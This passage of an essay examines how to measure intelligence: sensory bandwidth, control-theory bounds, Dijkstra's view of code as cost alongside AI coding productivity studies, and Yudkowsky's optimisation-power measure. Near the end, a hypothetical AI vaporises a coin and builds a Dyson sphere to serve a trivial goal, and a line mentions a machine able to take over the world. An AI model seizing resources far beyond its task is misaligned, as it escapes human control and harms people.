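LeCun has since changed the numbers. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes his estimates of about one megabyte per second for the optic nerve and 10¹⁴ bytes for a model's training text. At that rate, the child takes in 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes, which LeCun rounds up to 10¹⁴. In 2026 he told an audience in Paris that a child has seen about as much data as all the text on the internet contains, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. The child's total is therefore no longer fifty times the model's, mostly because LeCun cut his estimate for the optic nerve by a factor of 20.

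Both of his estimates are defensible. Zheng and Meister calculate that the million fibres from one eye, each firing 50 times a second at two bits per signal, could carry at most about 100 megabits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* cites an estimate of 10 megabits per second. The table shows what each rate implies for a child's first 16,000 waking hours.

| What one counts | Rate for both eyes | Total by age four |
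|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the cones | 400 megabytes per second | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ bytes |
| Capacity of the optic nerves, from Zheng and Meister | 25 megabytes per second | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes |
| Optic nerves, LeCun in 2024 | 20 megabytes per second | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes |
| Output of the retinas, from *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* | 2.5 megabytes per second | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's later figure | 1 megabyte per second | 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes |
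| Information used, at 10 bits per second | 1.25 bytes per second | 7.2 × 10⁷ bytes |

LeCun's comparison reverses if we count only the information a person uses. By that measure, the child has taken in 72 megabytes. At Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, 10¹³ tokens of text contain nearly 5 terabytes, about 65,000 times as much.

Video data is also very repetitive, because most points in an image resemble their neighbours and the same points a moment earlier. LeCun answers, in Le's summary, that programs need this redundancy to learn. In self-supervised learning, a program learns by predicting some parts of its data from others, which is possible only if the parts are related. He has a point, since a program can learn nothing from random noise, even though noise contains as many bits as a channel can carry.

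However, LeCun admits that the method has worked much better on text than on video. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he explains that a program can assign a probability to every possible next word but not to every possible next frame, because video is full of details that nobody could predict. The program has to learn which details to ignore. LeCun thinks that picking out useful information and discarding the rest is at the root of intelligence. If so, extra bandwidth gives a system more information, but its intelligence depends on how well it selects what is useful.

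The success of language models is also evidence against judging intelligence by the number of bytes a system takes in. Models trained mainly on text now write long computer programs and prove difficult theorems, which no four-year-old can do. These abilities don't come from text alone, because many of the models also learned from images and from practice on problems with checkable answers. Robots are still much worse than people at housework, and LeCun says no machine can match a house cat in the physical world. This uneven record suggests that the kind of data matters at least as much as the amount, since people rarely write down what they learn by handling things.

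Frank (2023) estimates that a child who grows up hearing little language may have heard only 6 million words by the age of five, about a millionth of what LeCun's model reads. Such a child can still learn the rules of a new board game. Frank wrote that language models trained on as few words as a person hears could at best produce incoherent text. Children may make up for hearing fewer words with what they see, as LeCun believes, or they may learn more from each word.

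Blind children provide a partial test of how much intelligence depends on sensory bandwidth. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* quotes older estimates of 10⁷ bits per second for vision, 10⁶ for touch, and 10⁵ for hearing and smell. By these figures, a child without sight lacks about 90% of normal sensory bandwidth. Yet blind children learn to talk and reason, and nobody thinks they are a tenth as intelligent as other children. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun replies that they get their data through touch. That may be true, but it would still mean that about a tenth of normal bandwidth is enough to learn to talk and reason.

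### Learning from very few bits

Yudkowsky imagined a far more extreme case in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One day, stars begin to brighten or dim, timed so that one change reaches Earth each second. The changes stop after about a month and a half, having carried 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. The cones of one eye can transmit that much in three milliseconds.

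Almost everyone on Earth who can help sets to work. The bits nearly repeat every 32 places and again every 16,384, which suggests a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each. After some years, two theories remain. The grid may be a flat picture of objects in five-dimensional space, or it may be a cellular automaton, a simulated world whose cells change by fixed rules. Because a complicated theory can fit any data after the fact, the scientists show bright students only the first 32 rows and check whether the students' theories predict the other 224.

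Ten years later, another grid arrives from the stars. It is consistent with small movements of the five-dimensional objects, but not with any of the leading automaton theories. The next grid shows how the movements change, and by the fifth the scientists can predict almost exactly what they will see. The grids are frames of a video in which aliens who are not very intelligent are trying to teach humanity the word "rock".

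At one grid per decade, this civilisation receives one bit every 75 seconds. It learns so much because it has ten years to think about each frame and tests its theories honestly. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. On average, each additional bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, but half a megabyte is enough to halve them up to about four million times.

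Yudkowsky also suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. He means only that it would have thought of the theory, perhaps while still preferring Newton's. It couldn't confirm general relativity from the video, however intelligent it was, because the two theories' predictions for an apple differ by far less than a webcam can detect.

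The story is limited as evidence because Yudkowsky decided that the scientists would succeed. It illustrates what information theory permits, but we can't infer from it that real minds could do the same. The civilisation also makes up for its tiny bandwidth with an enormous amount of thinking. That is a good argument against measuring intelligence by sensory input, but someone who prefers to measure it by processing power could use the same story to support their view.

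### What can one observed bit achieve?

A theorem from control theory describes more exactly how much observation helps. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd compared controllers that observe a system before acting on it with controllers that act without observing it. A thermostat is an example of the first kind, and a hand brake, which does the same thing whatever the car is doing, is an example of the second.

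Touchette and Lloyd measured control as a reduction in entropy, which is uncertainty expressed in bits. A system with 1,024 equally likely states has 10 bits of it, and one whose state is certain has none. Their bound is:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

Here ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy an observing controller achieves, and ΔH_open is the most any blind controller could achieve. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state, X, and the controller's state, C, which is the number of bits the controller has learned about the system. Each bit learned therefore allows at most one more bit of entropy reduction than the blind maximum.

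In the simplest example, the system is a single bit, pictured as a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off. The controller can press a switch that reverses the lamp's state, or leave it alone. If it acts without looking, the lamp remains equally likely to be on or off, so ΔH_open is zero. If it looks first, it can press the switch only when the lamp is on, and the lamp always ends up off. The controller has then observed one bit and removed one bit of entropy, the most the bound allows. It wouldn't need to look if it had a button that always turned the lamp off.

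*Proof Explained* shows why the bound holds. Once a controller has observed the system and chosen an action, it is in the same position as a blind controller that takes the same action but starts with less uncertainty about the system. The action can't remove more entropy than the best blind controller could, so the controller's only advantage is the uncertainty it removed by observing, I(X; C).

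A controller can also waste what it observes. In a game from *Proof Explained*, a computer picks a random string of five bits. If the player enters the same string, the computer replaces it with 00000. Otherwise the string stays the same. A player who sees four of the five bits can guess the string correctly half the time, which reduces its entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. The player therefore removes only 2.17 bits of entropy after observing four bits.

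The bound does make sensory bandwidth essential for some tasks. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow quickly. If the uncertainty doubles at every step, and none of the controller's actions can slow this down, the controller must observe at least one bit per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. With a slower sensor, the uncertainty will grow however intelligent the controller is. For such tasks, the researcher at the workshop would have been right to ask about bandwidth, but only to check that the system had enough.

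Contributors to an online forum have discussed a similar-sounding question: how many bits of optimisation can one observed bit unlock? They measured optimisation by how precisely a system can bring about whatever goal it receives. If the system receives a random goal and an onlooker can learn 20 bits about that goal from the outcome alone, the system has performed 20 bits of optimisation. This measure differs from Yudkowsky's optimisation power, which depends on what would have happened by default. The conjecture was that each observed bit adds at most one bit of optimisation.

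A hypothetical combination lock shows that the conjecture is false. The lock lets its user set a million bits in any way, but only after entering a random 50-bit password. A user who doesn't know the password has one chance in 2⁵⁰ of getting in, and so can expect to control about a billionth of a bit. A user who has observed the password controls all million bits, which is 20,000 bits of optimisation for each bit observed.

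Observing a single bit can also greatly increase how much information a user can send. Suppose a device accepts a 1,000-bit number only if it is odd, or only if it is even, depending on a hidden bit. A user who knows the hidden bit can get 999 bits through every time, while one who doesn't will get about 500 through on average.

These examples satisfy Touchette and Lloyd's bound, though they seem to break it, because ΔH_open is defined as the most entropy a blind controller could remove from *any* initial distribution, including one in which the password never varies. Suppose the locked device contains a million random bits and the right password sets them all to zero. If the password is 50 random bits, a controller that reads it removes a million bits of entropy, while a blind controller removes almost none. But if the password were always the same, a blind controller could enter it and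 remove the full million. ΔH_open is therefore a million bits, and the bound requires only that 1,000,000 ≤ 1,000,000 + 50.

*Proof Explained* warns that the inequality would be false if both controllers had to start from the same distribution. The forum's conjecture did start both users from the same distribution, since the password was equally random for the user who saw it and the user who didn't. So Touchette and Lloyd attribute the million bits to the device, while the forum's measure attributes them to learning the password.

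Some knowledge works much like a password, in that a few bits can matter a great deal. Chemists need very few bits to record which catalyst makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, and farmers now feed billions of people with fertiliser made from that ammonia. A measure in bits per second would give those bits no more weight than the same number of bits about the colour of the laboratory walls.

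## Is hardware a cost, as Dijkstra said of lines of code?

Dijkstra's remark about lines of code, which Yudkowsky quoted at the workshop, comes from a talk about how universities should teach programming. Dijkstra was complaining about managers who counted a programmer's lines as output, and Yudkowsky applied the complaint to a researcher who counted a machine's memory and speed as intelligence. Recent studies of programmers who use AI mostly support Dijkstra. His argument is harder to apply to intelligence, because it assumes we already know what the program has to do.

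### What Dijkstra was complaining about

Dijkstra wrote *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* in 1988. Denning published it in a computing journal with replies from seven computer scientists (*Teaching Computing Science*, 1989). Dijkstra thought that computers were unlike anything before them, and that people misunderstood them by comparing them with familiar things. One such comparison treats programs as manufactured goods and programmers as the craftsmen who make them. He said this easily leads people to measure a programmer's productivity in lines of code per month.

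Dijkstra had two complaints about measuring programmers' productivity by lines of code. The first was that it "encourages the writing of insipid code". Suppose a program needs the same 20-line calculation in five places. A programmer can write the calculation once and call it with one line in each place, which takes 25 lines, or copy it out five times, which takes 100. The copied version earns four times the credit, but any mistake in the calculation has to be corrected five times.

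Dijkstra's second complaint was that managers counted lines of code as "lines produced" when they should have counted them as "lines spent". Lines would be part of a program's cost even if no programmer ever padded their code to impress anyone.

Dijkstra saw lines of code as a cost because he saw a program as a formula. The programmer has to derive the formula and then prove that it meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. A longer formula generally takes more work to derive and to prove correct. Likewise, a mathematician who doubles the length of a proof without proving anything more has not doubled her output.

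A puzzle from the same talk shows how a short argument can replace a long search. If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, can 31 dominoes, each the size of two adjacent squares, cover the remaining 62 squares? Trying every possible arrangement would be extremely laborious. But each domino covers one white square and one black square, and the missing corners are the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement will work. The same argument applies to the infinitely many other rectangles with sides of even length.

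Richard Hamming, one of the seven who replied, defended counting lines by pointing out that publishers often pay authors by the word. He admitted that both practices are ridiculous at times, but complained that Dijkstra "offers no other practical measure" of programming effort. This was a fair criticism, because managers do need to measure something. But effort is an input, so if lines measure effort, they belong on the cost side, where Dijkstra wanted them.

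Treating something as a cost doesn't always mean using less of it. In *Words Spent* (2025), the blogger vEnhance applies Dijkstra's phrase to students' writing. Many students explain the trivial steps of a solution at length and leave out the crucial details, perhaps because their schools set minimum word counts. They should use fewer words on the easy steps and more on the hard ones.

### Much more code, slightly more software

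Hamming's defence assumed that lines of code take effort to write. AI tools have reduced that effort, and researchers can now see how that affects a programmer's results.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The developers used three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as they type; agents that write code alongside them; and agents that complete whole tasks alone. The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. They didn't use non-adopters from the same week because many might have been using AI privately.

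The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool. A commit is a batch of changes that a developer records together, and a pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it joins the main program.

| What one counts | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
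| Releases | 1.3 |

A manager who counted lines would conclude that productivity had risen seventeenfold, but releases rose by 30%, so developers wrote about 13 times as many lines for each release. The release figure includes no effect from agents that work alone, because they can't release software themselves, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*.

Software that is released isn't necessarily useful. Demirer and colleagues also examined four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps were released overall, but their total use in the first three months did not rise in any of the four. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't show which.

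The researchers think the gains shrink because people still do some of the later work, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimated how easily extra code can replace this human effort, using a measure called the elasticity of substitution. It is zero when two inputs are useful only in a fixed proportion, and infinite when one can fully replace the other. Their estimate was 0.25. For illustration, suppose that the code, X, and the human effort, H, matter equally. Output is then:

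Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, output is also 1. If people put in no more effort, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a single software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests the company accepted. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare each one's output before and after, and account for other events at the company by looking at colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

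The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The researchers attribute a rise of about 50% to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, and the researchers can't tell how much of it was due to AI.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which the researchers reasonably took as evidence that developers hadn't met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Dijkstra might have replied that each change now took more lines. Pull requests that fixed bugs also increased faster than those that added features, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code. If AI introduces a bug and then fixes it, the company's measure counts both changes as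 output. The researchers acknowledge that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

The extra code also burdened the people who had to read it. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Humans reviewed 68% of them, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but this measure can miss problems that build up slowly.

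### Counting tokens

Some employers already judge staff by whether they use AI. He and colleagues cite Shopify, which expects all its staff to use AI well, and Coinbase, which fired engineers who wouldn't use AI coding tools. An employer could go further and count the tokens each employee uses. That would be even closer to the workshop proposal, because it would measure the computation an employee's work consumes.

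At the company that He and colleagues studied, a manager who judged developers by tokens would have greatly overestimated their improvement. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on tokens for the company's main AI tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. The token cost of one pull request rose from less than $2 to about $19. Part of the increase probably came from developers switching from an older tool, whose cost these figures leave out.

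The heaviest token users roughly tripled their output over nine months, while light users gained nothing. Productive developers may simply have found more uses for AI, but the tokens plausibly helped too. The company may have been right to give its developers unlimited tokens. Grading them by token use would have been harder to justify, because anyone can raise their score by leaving an agent running overnight.

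Lines of code can be a cost, as Dijkstra said, and still tend to increase with results. The developers who wrote more code did release more software, just as a bakery that uses more flour usually sells more bread, even though flour is an expense. Hardware could likewise be a cost and still tend to increase with intelligence.

### The task has to stay the same

Dijkstra's argument depends on the specification, which he described in his reply to the seven critics as a firewall between two problems. The "pleasantness problem" is whether a program that meets the specification is the program we want, and the "correctness problem" is how to write one that meets it. Two programs that meet the same specification are equally correct, so we need to compare only their cost in lines of code, and the shorter one is better.

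Yudkowsky's question at the workshop included the same condition, since he asked about agents that accomplish *the same task*. Without that condition, the argument fails even for code. A text editor without an undo command takes fewer lines than one with it, but most people would accept the extra lines to have undo.

Several of Dijkstra's critics doubted that programmers can settle the specification first. Richard Karp quoted two colleagues with long experience of large software systems. Richard Fateman said that programmers often begin with an incomplete goal and discover the rest as they work, and John Ousterhout said that many of the subtlest bugs occur because people were wrong about how the system should behave. M. H. van Emden added that we can find out what we want by writing a specification, running a program that meets it and discovering that we wanted something else.

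The difficulty is greater for intelligence, because we value it largely for coping with tasks nobody specified in advance. A system with more memory than its current task needs may look wasteful, but it may also be the only one that can handle a later task.

Even for a single task, how much of the hardware looks unnecessary depends on how one describes the task. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested chess as a case where computing power is a good measure of intelligence. Suppose a chess program can beat a beginner by examining a thousand positions per move, but needs a hundred million to beat a grandmaster. Nearly all of the larger search is waste if the task is to beat the beginner, but the smaller search isn't an efficient way to beat the grandmaster, because it fails.

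A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* suggested that something is a resource only if using it for one goal makes it unavailable for another. By this definition, a program that fills a gigabyte of otherwise idle memory uses almost no resources, apart from a little electricity. If another program needs that gigabyte, the memory does count as a resource. The lines of code that Dijkstra called a cost are different, because somebody has to write and check them whether or not the computer is busy.

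### Code length, memory and time

Another of Yudkowsky's readers objected that code length shouldn't be confused with memory and processing time. This is correct, and a shorter program can even need more memory or processing time than a longer one.

In the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. A very short program that restates this definition, and recalculates the earlier numbers every time it uses them, takes about 12.6 billion additions to find the 50th number. A slightly longer program that stores the last two numbers takes only 48. The first program is better by Dijkstra's count of lines, but it does about 260 million times as much arithmetic.

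Yudkowsky could answer that he was only drawing an analogy. Wages and rent are different quantities too, and a business can often spend more on one to save on the other, but both are still costs. The Fibonacci programs show that a program has several costs, and that a programmer may have to choose which to reduce.

More seriously, Dijkstra's reason for treating lines as a cost doesn't apply to hardware. He objected to long programs because people have to derive them and prove them correct. Adding memory doesn't add to that work, and may even let a programmer write a simpler program. Dijkstra did complain in the same talk about computer engineers who behaved as if progress were all a matter of "higher bit rates and more flops per second", so he would probably have disliked the workshop proposal. But he was arguing that computing needed more mathematics, and he didn't say how to measure a machine's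 intelligence.

Lines of code also differ from memory in that the programmer writes the lines, while the program uses the memory. One reader warned Yudkowsky against confusing an agent's intelligence with its creator's. If a puzzle program needs little memory because its programmer thought of a good rule, the programmer seems to deserve the credit.

In the comments on *Optimization*, Yudkowsky said we should compare Kasparov with Deep Blue rather than with its programmers, who worked hard once and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button. This comparison makes sense for judging who plays better chess. It is less helpful for deciding who deserves credit for efficiency, because Deep Blue did not invent its search method. The case for crediting a machine is stronger when it has learned its own methods.

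### The supercomputer and the phone

The next objection, from a reader, is that in ordinary English intelligence means power, not efficiency. The reader imagined an AI on a supercomputer that thinks at the level of a third-grade pupil, and another on a phone that thinks at a second-grade level with a thousandth of the resources. We would still call the supercomputer's AI more intelligent, the reader argued. Yudkowsky's condition doesn't apply to this example, because the two systems don't do the same things equally well.

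This is probably right as a claim about ordinary English. Teachers don't lower a pupil's marks for having a large brain or eating a lot.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* goes further and argues that powerful intelligence needs a lot of computation. It suggests measuring "intelligence power" by the mutual information between the actions an agent could take now and the states of the world it could observe later. This measure is high when the agent can bring about many different futures by choosing different actions. The essay argues that an agent can do this only by predicting the results of its actions, which takes a lot of computation.

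The conclusion is plausible for complicated goals, but it doesn't follow from the definition. Someone with 20 switches, each controlling one lamp, can produce about a million patterns of light. That is 20 bits of mutual information, even if the person flips the switches at random and has no idea what they do. We need prediction to *choose* a good pattern, so a measure of intelligence would also have to account for what the agent wants.

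If we disregard time and resources completely, the "best" method is usually to try everything, as Tim Tyler pointed out in a comment on *Optimization*. A program that checks every arrangement of a Rubik's cube is certain to find the shortest solution, but there are about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so it would take more than a thousand years at a billion per second. If we ignored time, we would have to rate this program as better at the cube than Tommy Cherry, who needed 12.78 seconds.

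In practice, people who equate intelligence with power avoid this problem by setting a time limit. They rarely mention it because everyone already expects an answer within a person's lifetime. A time limit is a limit on resources, so even the ordinary meaning of intelligence includes some concern for efficiency, though less than Yudkowsky wanted.

Yudkowsky also accepted that power matters most for some purposes. In the same essay, he wrote that the idea of a powerful optimisation process is all we need to discuss whether an AI could help or harm humanity on a global scale. A machine that could take over the world would still be dangerous if it wasted electricity.

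We could learn more about the phone and the supercomputer by running the phone's program on the supercomputer. If it outperforms the third-grade AI, it was the better design and lacked only hardware. If it gains nothing, its efficiency was of limited use, like that of a pocket calculator, which is very efficient but won't learn to write essays however much memory we give it. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* proposed treating this ability to use additional resources as one dimension of intelligence. The suggestion is good because it treats hardware as an input without assuming that the system that needs the least is the best.

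### Hardware as an investment

A later reader argued that Yudkowsky had missed the researcher's point. The reader thought the researcher had anticipated the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI systems become more intelligent largely by growing larger and using more computation. Yudkowsky, in this reader's view, had turned a claim about how intelligence grows into one about efficiency by adding the words "to accomplish the same task".

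This is a generous reading of a remark that nobody recorded at the time, but it is the most interesting one. If more hardware reliably makes AI systems more capable, memory and speed are some evidence of how intelligent a system is likely to be. Yudkowsky's question is not an objection to this, because the larger system would do tasks the smaller one couldn't.

However, even if the researcher was right about scale, hardware would still be an input, though a good investment, and people can buy an input without getting the result. If investors rated AI laboratories by the size of their computers, a laboratory could raise its rating by installing more processors and leaving them idle. Dijkstra's complaint about insipid code applies here almost unchanged. Although an AI system doesn't add memory to itself to improve its rating, the people who build it might.

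The reader's objection therefore supports using hardware to predict intelligence but not to define it. A predictor must also be tested against results, and it may stop working when people start optimizing for it.

Yudkowsky's later position was more modest than his question at the workshop. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of minds and leaves others unranked. He would rank one mind above another if it performed better with the same resources. For example, he thought human engineers given natural selection's 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would make far better products than biology has.

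This version of the argument holds up well. If two systems get the same results, the one that uses fewer resources is more efficient, and if they use the same resources, the one that gets better results is more capable. The hardware itself doesn't count as an achievement in either case. But we can't conclude that a system is less intelligent because it uses more, since it may also be doing more. The supercomputer gets better results than the phone but uses a thousand times the resources, and we can't work out from Dijkstra's remark how much a school grade is worth.

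## How can the results of intelligence be counted in bits?

To compare the supercomputer's AI with the phone's, we need a unit for results as well as for resources. Yudkowsky's measure, optimisation power, counts results in bits. He explained it at more length in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), six weeks after *Optimization*. The calculation is simple, but critics have found that it gives some trivial tasks very high scores and some important ones scores close to zero.

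### Ranking, counting and taking a logarithm

The calculation has three steps:

1. Rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best, by the system's own preferences.
2. Find the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system achieved. If some outcomes are likelier than others by default, add up their probabilities instead of counting them.
3. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of that share.

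As a formula, the optimisation power of an outcome x is:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Here P is the default distribution, the probabilities of the outcomes if the system did nothing.

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and a system achieves the second best. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the score is −log₂(¼), or 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and the worst would score zero because every outcome is at least as good as the worst. If only one outcome in a million is at least as good as the one achieved, the score is −log₂(1/1,000,000), or about 20 bits.

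The logarithm lets us add up scores from unrelated tasks. A system that hits a one-in-four target (2 bits) and a one-in-eight target (3 bits) has hit a one-in-32 target overall, which is 5 bits. The logarithm also keeps the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky notes that someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's, and hitting a one-in-a-trillion target scores only about 40 bits.

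A system that picks among the eight outcomes at random will average about 1.1 bits by luck. A very high score doesn't mean that the result is the best possible. A Toyota Corolla has roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost no arrangement of them is a car, let alone one as good as a Corolla. Yudkowsky calls the Corolla optimised but not optimal, because some arrangements would be faster and safer.

Other fields use much the same quantity. In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) propose a law of nature under which the "functional information" of stars, minerals and living things increases when they are subject to selection. To calculate a system's functional information, they take the same logarithm of the fraction of possible configurations that perform some function at least as well as that system does. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*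 (2015) describes an agent that draws random points until it hits its target. If the chance of a hit is one in a million, the agent needs a million draws on average, and the "decision complexity" is proportional to the logarithm of that number. Yudkowsky would credit the agent with about 20 bits of achievement, while the 2015 paper uses the same logarithm to measure the effort of deciding.

### What an observer has to know first

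Calculating a score requires knowing the system's preferences and the default distribution. Yudkowsky shows why preferences matter with the example of a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Someone who doesn't know how the switch is set forces it into the right position. By the laws of thermodynamics, this must release at least one bit of disorder elsewhere, perhaps as a single photon of waste heat. The person has gained one bit in something they care about at the expense of one bit in something they don't. A reader wondered whether another mind might see only the photon and conclude that someone making photons had hit the switch by accident.

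Observers usually have to infer a system's preferences from its behaviour, so it is easy to cheat by declaring that the system wanted exactly what happened and then giving it an enormous score. The economist Robin Hanson made this point in a comment on *Optimization*, but added that this problem doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice.

As a safeguard, Yudkowsky requires that a claim about preferences shorten the total description of what happened. Suppose someone releases a mouse 20 times in a maze of 1,024 squares. Recording where it stops takes 10 bits each time, or 200 bits in all. If it always stops at the cheese, an observer can name that square once in 10 bits and use perhaps 50 more to explain that the mouse seeks it out, for a total of 60 bits. If the mouse stops somewhere different each time, a claim that it wanted those squares in that order would itself take 200 bits to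 state, so it would not shorten the description.

There must also be no simpler explanation than a preference. If a coin always lands heads, we can say that without attributing a preference to it. Attributing preferences is most useful when we can predict the result but not the steps. For example, someone playing Deep Blue could confidently predict that they would lose without knowing any of the moves it would make.

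Yudkowsky also says that highly optimised results are strong evidence of an optimiser. A reader objected that this depends on what optimisers normally achieve. If every optimiser would manage at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. To judge the evidence, we have to compare how likely the result is with an optimiser and without one.

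Even an observer who knew the preferences and the defaults could rarely calculate the number of bits. For the Corolla, they would have to estimate what share of all arrangements of 10²⁹ atoms would make an equally good car. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky admits that nobody can measure optimisation power on any real-world problem. He regards such measurement as an ideal to approximate, like perfect reasoning about probabilities, which is also impossible in practice.

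Often it isn't clear which outcomes to count. One reader gave the example of compressing the human genome, which means finding a short program that reproduces it. We could count all programs of up to one gigabyte, or all programs of up to ten. The choice makes no difference to the programmer, who will start with short programs either way. But the larger limit allows about 2^72,000,000,000 times as many candidates, while the number that reproduce the genome and are no longer than the programmer's solution stays the same. If all candidates are equally likely by default, the programmer's score for finding the same program rises by about 72 billion bits. We can avoid this by giving shorter programs a higher default probability, but then the score depends on how much higher we make it.

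### Ten million identical bits

A reader named Toby asked Yudkowsky to compare two tasks that each require a program to output ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. In the second, the bits must make a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file.

Only two strings satisfy the first condition, all zeros and all ones, out of 2^10,000,000 possible strings. Success therefore scores:

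−log₂(2 / 2^10,000,000) = 9,999,999 bits.

Many more strings make a pleasing song than consist of identical bits, so the song scores less. If 2^1,000,000 strings make a pleasing song, for example, it scores 9 million bits. Yet the song takes far more work than the string of identical bits, which anyone can produce after one programming lesson.

Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because we see the pattern immediately. A mind that couldn't see it, and could only submit random strings to a black box that accepts or rejects them, would find the identical bits harder to produce because fewer strings are acceptable. He concluded that optimisation power measures something more basic than what impresses people.

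His reply is correct about blind guessing, but hardly anyone solves problems that way. The number of guesses needed would have about 3 million digits for the identical bits and about 2.7 million for the song. Both searches are hopeless, so we can infer little from the difference about which task needs more intelligence.

Another reader pointed out that the identical bits become easy again if the black box grades each try. Suppose the grade is the number of neighbouring pairs that match. A program can then work along the string, flip every bit from a given position onwards, and keep the change if the grade rises. It will finish in about ten million tries. Grades would help much less with the song, because whether one note sounds good depends on the others.

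Yudkowsky's better answer was to score the discovery of the method instead of the output. The Python program print("0"*10000000) has 19 characters, or 152 bits. A random string of that length has at least one chance in 2¹⁵² of being a working program, so finding one scores at most 152 bits. No program that short is likely to produce a good song. This score fits our intuitions much better, although the exact figure depends on the programming language. Yudkowsky admitted that there is no absolute measure of how easy a method is to find, unless one again assumes random selection.

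Comparing a system with random search doesn't solve Toby's problem either. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) measure biological intelligence by dividing the resources a random walk would use by those the organism uses, then taking the base-10 logarithm. A random walk through all possible strings would take so long to reach one with identical bits that Toby's program would still score about three million.

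A reader of Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gave another pair of tasks. One is to find the number that must be added to x to make z. The other is to set the variables in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. If each task has only one right answer, 100 bits long, both score 100 bits. Any pocket calculator can do the first, but no known method is fast for every case of the second. The odds of success by chance are therefore a poor measure of how sophisticated a method is.

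### Difficulty, value and ability

Armstrong complained that nobody had defined "a million random tries" exactly, and that the score measures how hard a solution is to find rather than how good it is. An AI's solution might take ten thousand more bits to find than the best human one but be only slightly better, and Armstrong saw no reason to fear such an AI.

One reply attributed this to the problem, which leaves little room for improvement. Suppose solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them have values of at least 0.99. A system needs only 1 bit to reach 0.99, and the next 100 bits can add at most 0.01. This seems right, and it explains why a high score may matter little. Anyone worried about what an AI might do would therefore need to know both its score in bits and how much those bits improve the outcome. Yudkowsky's switch is the opposite case, since saving the world scores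 only 1 bit, the same as correctly calling a coin toss.

A very capable AI can also get a low score. One reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that the next toss of a particular coin should not come up heads. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star, to power an endless check that the coin is gone. Its preferences distinguish only two outcomes, so it can't score more than about 1 bit, however much of the solar system it uses. Another reader imagined a brilliant AI that scores zero because it has sensors and electricity but no way to affect anything outside its computer.

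Great power doesn't require much intelligence. A village idiot who is told the password to an enormous abandoned bank account can bring about far more improbable results than Einstein. Hanson similarly asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth.

Yudkowsky replied that he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as the number of bits a system scores in one arbitrary domain. By this definition, a system must do well at many kinds of task, and do so efficiently. The idiot would probably fail at most other tasks, and the coin AI would do well if we could give it other goals. But to test a system on many tasks, somebody has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts.

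### Why not use utilities?

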